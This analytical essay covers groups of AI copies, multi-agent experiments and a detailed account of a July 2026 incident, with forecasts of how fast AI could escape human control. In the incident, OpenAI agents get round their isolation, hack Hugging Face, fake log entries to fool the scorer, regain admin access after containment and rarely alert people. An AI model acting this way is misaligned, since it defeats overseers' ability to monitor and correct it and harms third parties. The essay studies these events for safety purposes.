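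If the group votes only on P and Q and then works out the conclusion, it will release the program, although two of the three copies think it shouldn't. If it votes only on the release, it will hold the program back without an agreed reason. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always avoid this problem if it gives every member equal weight, treats every question alike and decides each one only from the votes on it. To be consistent, a group has to give up at least one of these conditions. Its view may then differ from what most of its members believe, which is partly why List and Pettit think a group can be an agent in its own right.

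### What unity costs

Shared memory would remove some disagreements, because each copy could read the reports that the others had seen. But if 1,000 copies each wrote a 100-word note every hour and every copy read all the notes, each would have to read 100,000 words an hour, and the group would have to read 100 million. Doubling the number of copies would quadruple the group's total. Summaries would reduce the reading but might omit a fact that one copy needed.

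Patel suggests that copies might communicate faster by exchanging internal representations directly than by writing notes. But Patel adds that writing could help the copies, because fitting their thoughts into a limited set of symbols may make them work out what matters. Written notes would also be easier for people to check.

Shared memory can spread mistakes and lies as easily as facts. If one copy misreads a test and records that a program is secure, the other copies may stop checking, and the group loses the benefit of separate judgements. Three copies that are each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will reach the right answer by majority vote about 90 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same faulty note, the vote is no better than a single opinion. An attacker could also mislead the whole group by planting just one note. Sotala and Valpola warn of a similar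 danger for merged minds, where an enemy might create a deliberately flawed mind and send it to join the group.

A leader could settle disagreements faster. In the voting example, one copy could prevent the contradiction by reading all three reports and deciding. But the leader can become a bottleneck. If 1,000 copies each need one decision an hour and every decision takes a minute, the group needs about 17 leaders. Patel would give the central AI more computing power and use many copies of it as managers. Those managers would then have to agree among themselves, so some of the original problem would return.

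A leader also passes its errors on to all its followers, and an attacker who captures or deceives it can direct them. Patel thinks a company's internal plans need an outside check, such as profits and losses, or they may drift away from reality. He also expects outside control to become harder, because the AI in charge would know almost everything about the company while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

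Merging weights would go further, by training one model on what all the copies had learned. Each new copy would start with that knowledge instead of having to look it up. But training takes time, and the copies would keep diverging between mergers. Sotala and Valpola expected the first stage of merging human brains through an artificial extension to take at least days, and more likely months or years. Software should be faster, although developers would still want to test the new model before replacing all the old ones.

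Hanson argued that copies that had specialised in different jobs might have no easy way to combine everything they had learned. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A group could keep its specialists and merge only some of their knowledge, but it would then be less unified.

Merging can also reveal disagreements or create new ones. Sotala and Valpola give the example of two minds that join to promote communism, then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Copies of one model should start with fewer differences, but they may have learned incompatible lessons from their work. If a bad lesson gets into the merged weights, every later copy inherits it.

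Shulman's superorganism protects shared values by repeatedly replacing copies with the same saved version, which discards much of what they learned. In Patel's company, the central AI instead keeps what its copies learn, so it can also absorb their errors and changed values. A group could test each lesson before accepting it, but testing takes time and may miss something. Merging more often keeps the copies more alike but leaves less time to catch a bad lesson before it reaches them all.

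## What have communicating copies done in practice?

Groups of AI agents have outperformed single agents on work that splits into separate parts, but they often do badly when the parts depend on one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and set up an organisation with coordinators, rules and shared projects. They cooperated readily but also got in one another's way, and most stopped running before reaching their main aim.

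### When several agents beat one

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts other agents to research different parts of the question, and combines their findings. On the company's own test of research questions, a group led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. One task was to identify every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The group split up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

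The group also used far more computing. Single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and groups about 15 times as many. A group therefore used about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, a ratio that Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* also gives. On a separate test of finding obscure facts, token count alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores, so part of the group's advantage probably came from doing more work rather than from cooperating. But a single agent could not easily have used the extra tokens, because models are poor at keeping track of that much text at once.

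Early versions of the system wasted much of this effort. Lead agents started 50 helpers for simple questions, and the helpers distracted one another with updates. When a lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one helper studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic reduced the duplication by having the lead agent give each helper a precise task. The helpers could not coordinate among themselves, so the system was more like a manager with contractors than a group of equals.

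Adding more agents can also make the answers worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests with different numbers of copies of the same model. For each of two models with about 70 billion parameters, accuracy on reasoning tasks fell sharply once the group grew past its best size. Accuracy fell less on tasks that mainly needed knowledge. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently failed to benefit from working in groups.

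Voting avoids some of these problems, because no agent has to build on another's mistake. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) cites a result where five agents reached 89 per cent on a programming test by voting. According to the paper, it is still an open question when a group beats one strong agent with tools. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that, for agents that serve users, the burden of proof is on whoever proposes using a group.

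### Experiments with teams of equals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments closer to the society of copies that the claim describes. In one, 45 agents with the same instructions and a shared forum looked for security weaknesses in 15 open-source programs. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 weaknesses using 27 million tokens, while independent agents, each assigned to its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

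The group used about 100,000 tokens per weakness, and the independent agents used about 310,000. But the independent agents had to search the core code, while the group could search anywhere and made about half of its finds outside that code. Counting only the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods similarly efficient. They did find different weaknesses, with only 12 on both lists, and the group's members built their own tools and specialised.

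The agents did much worse when they had to build something together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create an online fantasy game in 12 hours. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the finished program, especially with older models. Eighty copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most changes accepted. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

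Similarity caused some of the failures. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the game the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. They all lost points, even though identical copies can, in theory, treat their similarity as a reason to cooperate.

Copies can also fail to pool what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, and a group mind would need to do at least as well.

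Newer models were better at ending conflicts peacefully. In the experiment where each of three copies had to convert the same program into a different language, 98 per cent of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some Mythos 5 agents held a contest to choose the language, and the losers cooperated by accepting the result, even though this meant abandoning their users' instructions.

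### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's creators meant this to be possible for every program, but they estimate that it is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of them. Many agents got round their isolation and tried to deceive the automated scoring.

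METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did together. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 95 per cent of these were copies of an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

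Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They had the main board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, mostly very long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though it was one of the models involved. METR warns that the model's accounts were often biased in favour of the agents and may have made their coordination look more impressive than it was. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report.

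The basic counts are more reliable than the accounts of motives. The investigators' software traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them. The accounts of motives rely on what the agents wrote while deciding what to do, which may not show what determined their choices.

### Coordinators, rules and mailboxes

The main board began when an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for help. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. Some messages were so short that an outsider could hardly have understood them, but other agents often understood them immediately. METR suggests that shared training and similar tasks may have given the agents enough common background to do this.

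About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could do more work before its run ended. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over the research. METR calls this successor PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of its name removed. The successor chose to send hundreds of assignments to other agents rather than do all the work itself.

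METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from near 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators were running the Hugging Face attack. Agents also passed parts of their assignments on to others, so its influence was wider than these figures suggest. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to it. Most agents were not working for PHASEONE[big], but Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the full report, says that it orchestrated a significant fraction of the research into cheating.

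The agents also made rules for shared files and equipment. Each item could have an "owner" who controlled it, and agents used "hold" to ask others to wait and "veto" to block a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A second agent had a spare copy but worried about breaking the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the second agent and agreed to leave the file alone.

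Agents did not always follow these rules, or followed them only in form. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then took their silence as permission. Another asked for a hold, found that someone had changed its files anyway, and suspected that a reckless or hostile agent was responsible.

The board soon became hard to read. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level entries took up 14 megabytes, about as much text as twenty novels. One agent responded by creating a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. Five hours later, another agent created its own, apparently without knowing about the first, and about five hours after that a different agent left a message there. Later that day, an agent saw a third mailbox and deliberately copied the convention, and its own mailbox eventually collected 124 entries. The idea spread partly by imitation, but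 similar agents facing the same problem could also invent it separately.

A few agents traded favours. One offered to watch over another's file in return for the same help, so that either file would survive if its owner stopped running. METR found very little explicit trade of this kind. Most agents shared their findings without asking for anything in return.

The agents began signing messages on 13 July, after one of them accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. A cryptographic signature lets an agent mark a message so that others can check the mark but can't easily forge it. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys for checking their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient appears to have trusted a signature without checking it. More agents found the board after 13 July and adopted the same system, so the practice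 outlasted some of the agents that started it.

### Pressure to risk a task

Some of the group's experiments could make an agent fail its own task and end its run, so only the other agents would benefit from the result. In many cases, PHASEONE[big] appointed a long-running agent to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

Some recruiters pressed agents to take part in experiments. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent argued that the reluctant one had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut feeling was to refuse, but it gave in, citing fairness and the benefit to the group. METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment. In another case, an agent was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

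Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, although they looked like members of a superorganism giving themselves up for the group. They believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a correct answer in the wrong way, which the agents called being "poisoned". One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated before agreeing to end its run. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

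Agents sometimes refused when they had more to lose. The agent that first proposed one of these risky experiments later prepared an ambitious version to run on itself. It estimated that the experiment had at least a 10 per cent chance of ruining its task and less than a 5 per cent chance of helping, so it cancelled the plan minutes before finishing. By then, several other agents had tried the idea.

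### Why they joined, and who refused

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during the busiest hour for joining, and list every reason each agent had written down:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared equipment or login details | 66 |
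| To explore whatever was there | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and the first two reasons were often hard to tell apart. But nearly all the agents had a reason to join that could also help with their own tasks, and only about a fifth mentioned helping the others. Agents expressed concern for the group more clearly in other projects, where they shared tools that were of no use to them or collected information that would arrive only after they had stopped running. METR did not notice agents free-riding on the others' work.

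Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third continued to use stolen login details but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

The agents also sometimes restrained one another. One agent found a way to send email from a compromised account and asked the group whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it used the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face login details.

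None of the agents in the transcripts tried to warn a person. The investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting the problem was not their job or saw no obvious way to do it. Others reported their concerns to the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

### How united were they?

The strongest evidence for unity is how quickly the agents changed direction together. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. Hundreds left other projects within hours, and the agents divided the attack into separate lines of work that no person had assigned.

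However, these 533 agents were far from a random sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which 1,200, or at most about 6 per cent, used the board. Most of the others may never have found it. The agents that found it had usually been looking for a way to cheat, often because their tasks were impossible. A general method of cheating would have helped all of them, so even agents that cared only about their own tasks had a reason to work together.

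Training may also have encouraged the agents to treat messages from strangers as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. METR did not have permission to investigate how the behaviour arose.

The group did several things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even over a very long run. Some experiments were possible only because one agent could end its run and leave the results to others. The agents could also correct one another. For example, one predicted when their machines would next reset and told others to prepare, but they soon found the prediction was wrong.

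But by 13 July, the group had not found a general way to make the scoring accept impossible tasks. A large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped abruptly early on 12 July, so we don't know whether the group would have succeeded with more time. METR also could not tell how much of the coordination had helped the agents rather than distracted them.

The agents also wasted most of their effort because of a shared mistake. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out the test's answers. They did not submit them because they believed, from reading a paper about the test, that the scoring would also check how they had got them. METR understands that OpenAI had not included this check, so the answers would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get round it. The mistake was hard to discover because an agent's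 run normally ended when it submitted an answer. By sharing information, the agents had also spread the false belief to every new arrival.

### Swarm, tribe or single mind?

In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who campaigns for a halt to AI development, compares a swarm of agents to a colony of bees. Bees collect food, reproduce and fight off predators for the good of the hive, and Krueger says they may be better viewed as having "one single mind". The comparison fits the way the agents divided work and put information where others could use it. But unlike worker bees, which don't negotiate over whether to die for the hive, these agents weighed the harm to their own tasks, delayed and sometimes refused. They also needed signatures to know who was speaking, and rules to stop one agent from undoing another's work.

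Michael Morris, who studies the psychology of groups, argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026) that the agents were a tribe rather than a swarm. He explains that members of a swarm respond to their neighbours without a leader or a shared plan, while members of a tribe copy useful behaviour, follow respected members and keep up traditions, which lets knowledge build up over time. His description of a tribe fits the spread of mailboxes, the use of precedents and the notes that PHASEONE10841 left for its successor.

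Morris thinks these behaviours emerged spontaneously, in the same steps as in human evolution but much faster. But the agents had learned from human writing, which is full of vetoes, owners, recruiters and appeals to fairness, and they may also have been trained in teamwork. They could have been reproducing human institutions they already knew rather than repeating the process that first created them. Morris also compares the agents' attempts to alter their records to people managing their reputations, but the agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool an automated scorer.

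The July agents fit best as a society on the scale from rivals to a group mind, with some members willing to act like parts of a superorganism. They shared a great deal of information, but each agent read only some of it, kept its own task and could disagree with the others. To test their loyalty better, investigators could give copies solvable tasks and a full budget, then ask them to fail for the benefit of strangers. The investigators could not run this test on the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

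## How quickly could such a system leave human control?

How quickly such a system could leave human control depends on how fast AI's capability rises, how fast its copies spread, and how fast people notice trouble and act. People lose control if AI improves and spreads faster than they can respond.

Keeping control of an AI depends on how fast its capabilities grow relative to people's ability to supervise it. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that automated research may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. A faster takeoff would be little harder to supervise if AI sped up all of these equally, but it is unlikely to. An AI can read a million log entries in minutes, but committees still need time to meet and courts need time to hear both sides.

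### How fast could capability rise?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, people might lose control before anyone noticed anything unusual. A slow one would give governments time to try out new institutions and correct their mistakes.

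In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would bring much faster growth than today's. He expected a slow takeoff because somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, and the worse one will already have changed the economy.

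Hyperbolic growth counts as slow on this definition, even though it reaches infinity at a finite date T. Each doubling takes half the time remaining until T, so the four-year doubling begins eight years before T and the first one-year doubling begins two years before T. People would have six years of warning between the starts of these two doublings.

Outsiders would get less warning if AI improved inside a company before it affected the economy. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, along with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and others.

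The paper also estimates that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all AI research, the returns to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck appeared. These are large assumptions, and the paper calls the evidence on computing power mixed. The estimate fits Bostrom's moderate takeoff much better than his fast one.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives a timeline for both the race claim and the copies claim. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027. By September it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. The copies work as a collective and have aims of their own. A Chinese rival, which has stolen an earlier model, is about two months behind.

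In October, OpenBrain's overseers learn that Agent-4 may be working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, they keep going because their rival is so close. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and this successor later makes a deal with the Chinese AI. The two AIs agree on a joint successor, which people accept as part of a peace treaty and which kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the overseers cut Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, catch them lying, and replace them with a model that is easier to inspect.

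The narrow lead matters mainly because it shortens the overseers' response to Agent-4. Two months is enough time to investigate, but they fear they would lose the race if they took that long. In the scenario, rival AIs also bargain with each other more successfully than the governments that own them, so a close race does not keep either AI under control. The scenario illustrates how the claims could fit together, but it is not evidence that they will.

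Early in 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The scenario puts thirty months between its publication and the decision in October 2027. At 65 per cent of the pace, that period would last about 46 months, and the decision would come in early 2029. But the grading covers a year in which people still did most AI research, so it hardly tests the acceleration that the later dates depend on.

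### How fast could copies spread?

If 100 copies escaped and their number doubled every week, there would be 102,400 after ten weeks (100 × 2^10). To keep doubling, they would need twice as many computers every week, and they would eventually run short of machines to steal or money to rent more.

The usual way to model such a limit is to slow growth as the available room fills up:

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)

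Here N is the number of copies, K is the largest number that the available computers or income can support, and g is the growth rate when N is far below K. If each copy needs a chip that rents for about $1,000 a month, and the copies together can earn $10 million a month, K is 10,000. The table compares unlimited growth with growth under this cap. The last column shows growth with no cap when defenders remove 40 per cent of the copies after each weekly doubling.

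| Weeks | No limit | Room for 10,000 | 40 per cent removed weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 388 | 144 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2,443 | 249 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 5,639 | 358 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 9,118 | 619 |
| 15 | 3,276,800 | 9,970 | 1,541 |

The capped and unlimited populations look much the same for the first few weeks, so early growth is a poor guide to where it will stop. Removing copies makes a difference immediately. At 50 per cent a week the population stops growing, and at 60 per cent it shrinks by a fifth each week. If defenders wait until week five to start removing 60 per cent, they will face 3,200 copies and need almost sixteen weeks to get back to 100.

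Copies inside a developer's data centre don't have to multiply this way, because the developer starts them. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's prediction that by about 2027 a single computing cluster will be able to run millions of AI instances at superhuman speed. If those copies were already running, only a behaviour would have to spread from one to the next.

In July 2026, the number of OpenAI agents using an unauthorised message board rose from one to about 1,200 in five days. The agents did not copy themselves. OpenAI launched them in batches, and new arrivals found the board. METR notes that many more joined as OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. A limit on rented chips or stolen servers would not have slowed this growth.

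### How quickly did people respond in July 2026?

The unauthorised communication began two months before the attack on Hugging Face, during training. The agents used Artifactory, a service that OpenAI had given them for downloading software. These are the main dates in the technical report from OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent that can't find a file leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. By the next day, others are finding such notes. |
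| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test and an improvised message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use crashes Artifactory. OpenAI takes it offline and revokes their credentials. |
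| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start the main message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | Agents gain control of an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert starts an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack and takes steps to contain them. |
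| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement. |

OpenAI connected its agents with the attack 69 days after the first note and about eight weeks after the first sighting by its own staff. The main board had existed for 11 days when the alert of 19 July arrived. OpenAI started shutting the activity down about a day later.

Most of the delay therefore came from people failing to understand or pass on what someone had already seen. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. The response to the 27 June alert is even more troubling, because the responders found the board and let the run continue.

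A delay of this length would matter more if AI were improving faster. At ten times today's pace, AI would improve as much in those 69 days as it now does in nearly two years. Even a delay of hours would be serious, because once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain high-level access to several of the company's clusters.

### What ended the activity

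The attack slowed early on 12 July, before OpenAI knew about it, when many of the agents stopped for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from an open-weight Chinese model, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Other agents continued inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. A scheme can therefore outlast the copies that began it if its files survive, even when later agents run a different model.

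On 20 July, OpenAI began blocking the hacking test altogether. It disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July and shut down one overlooked version from the same family on 29 July. People could have stopped the agents at any time, so the incident was a loss of oversight, and people recovered fairly easily once they knew what was happening.

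The agents could have made this harder by hiding their actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. The agents meant to fool the automated scorer, but human investigators would rely on the same records.

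OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because the company improved the system using what it learned from the investigation. Staff also have to act on an alert, and they did not act on the one on 27 June. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agents needed 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, so that is fast enough to matter if staff follow the rule even when a pause is expensive.

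People can also gain time by slowing the growth of AI capabilities. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested new safeguards. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They want the tools ready in advance because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. But a company that pauses alone in a close race loses part of its lead.

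### Three forecasts from 2026

Amodei gave the most specific forecast in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes him as saying that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar behaviour could "be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast covers what a swarm could do between roughly March and September 2027, but not whether one would try or whether people could later remove the botnet.

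Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July incident, felt that it was "more than 50 per cent of the way" to a complete AI takeover, Kevin Roose reports in a New York Times column reprinted by The Indian Express. She was describing how far AI had come, not the probability of a takeover. She compared the July agents with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. She thought that another jump of the same size could be enough.

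Cotra expects agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company within about six months. She thinks such a group could lead to a takeover over a longer period. The copies would tamper with the systems meant to find them and recruit newer models, while the company kept supplying chips and handing them more of its work. An AI company is a much better hiding place than a stolen server, but every stage requires the company to keep missing the evidence. OpenAI missed such evidence for eight weeks, even though the agents were making little effort to hide from people.

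Chan and colleagues report that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they take seriously the possibility that AI research could be fully automated within a few years. They argue that if an intelligence explosion followed, people would have less time to respond and would understand less of the research. They do not say when people might lose control. Their forecast is slower and more conditional than Amodei's, but the two could easily both be right, because a swarm might do enormous damage to the internet in 2027 without AI research being fully automated.

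All three forecasts come from people close to the subject, and Amodei runs a company that competes with OpenAI. Cotra was best placed to observe the agents' behaviour, but her judgement of how far they had progressed rests on one extraordinary case. None of the three had a record of similar events against which to calibrate their forecast.

### Why it might take much longer

The July agents ran on OpenAI's chips and depended on the company for every step. At Hugging Face they installed a small program that checked for new commands every five seconds, while the model stayed at OpenAI. This let them control dozens of machines without copying any weights, but the program would have received no new commands without the agents. To survive a shutdown, a population of agents would have to move its weights to suitable chips elsewhere, and it would face the same difficulties of transfer, cost and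 detection that limit self-replication.

Security experts also doubt that a botnet could take over the whole internet, IBTimes UK reports, because the internet is fragmented and an AI botnet would need a lot of resources. A few copies could direct many hijacked computers through small programs like the one at Hugging Face, which weakens the second objection. Fragmentation is harder to overcome, since a flaw in one company's software may not exist in another's. An attacker could still cause great harm by disrupting a few large providers that banks and airlines depend on, but this would fall far short of permanent control.

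The conditions of the July test were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the board. In a later test, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But even a reduction from one attempted attack in every ten runs to one in every thousand would leave about 50 attempts in 50,000 runs.

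Physical production is slower than software. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who note that even the best ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, specialised supply chains and regulation might hold back even a superhuman AI. An AI that wanted to do without people would need power stations, chip factories and machines to repair them. Until it had those, destroying human society would also destroy its own supplies. This dependence gives people some protection against sudden extermination, but it does less to keep them in control, since an AI could leave them at work and still decide what they did.

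Defenders can also use AI, as Hugging Face did. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack in mostly digital fields such as hacking. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and deliver each dose of vaccine.

A real takeover attempt might also be hard to recognise among ordinary failures. IBTimes UK describes outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, although he was 98 per cent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to causes such as a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network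 capacity. Nobody involved reported evidence of malicious AI. Repeated false alarms could make officials slower to believe a real warning.

### Giving up control gradually

People could also lose control by handing decisions to AI until they can't take them back, even if no AI escapes or attacks. Each step might be sensible. For example, a bank might let AI approve small loans, find that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, and then let it approve large ones. Competitors would have to do the same or charge more. After some years the bank may be unable to operate without the AI, even though it still has the right to switch it off.

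In an invented example, an electricity company employs 200 people who can run the grid by hand and needs at least 80 of them to do it safely. AI takes over the work, and the company stops training replacements. If a tenth of the remaining experts leave each year, the number falls below 80 in the ninth year. Nothing draws attention to this, because the AI is working well and nobody is trying to stop it.

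AI companies are already handing over work much faster than this. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. They warn that people could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems as they do less of the research. The investigators of the July incident already needed one of the models involved to read most of the evidence for them.

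Governments could also lose control to AI because they act slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A government that is too slow may delegate more decisions to AI, which speeds up its response but leaves people with less of the control they were trying to protect.

An organisation can depend on AI without losing control of it, just as a city can depend on electricity without being governed by it. The organisation can keep some control if it is able to switch to another supplier. This safeguard fails if one project dominates the market, or if the available AIs share the same hidden aim. Organisations can also keep enough trained people and practise working without AI, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. However, an electricity company that did this would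 have to keep paying for skills it almost never used, while its competitors saved the money.
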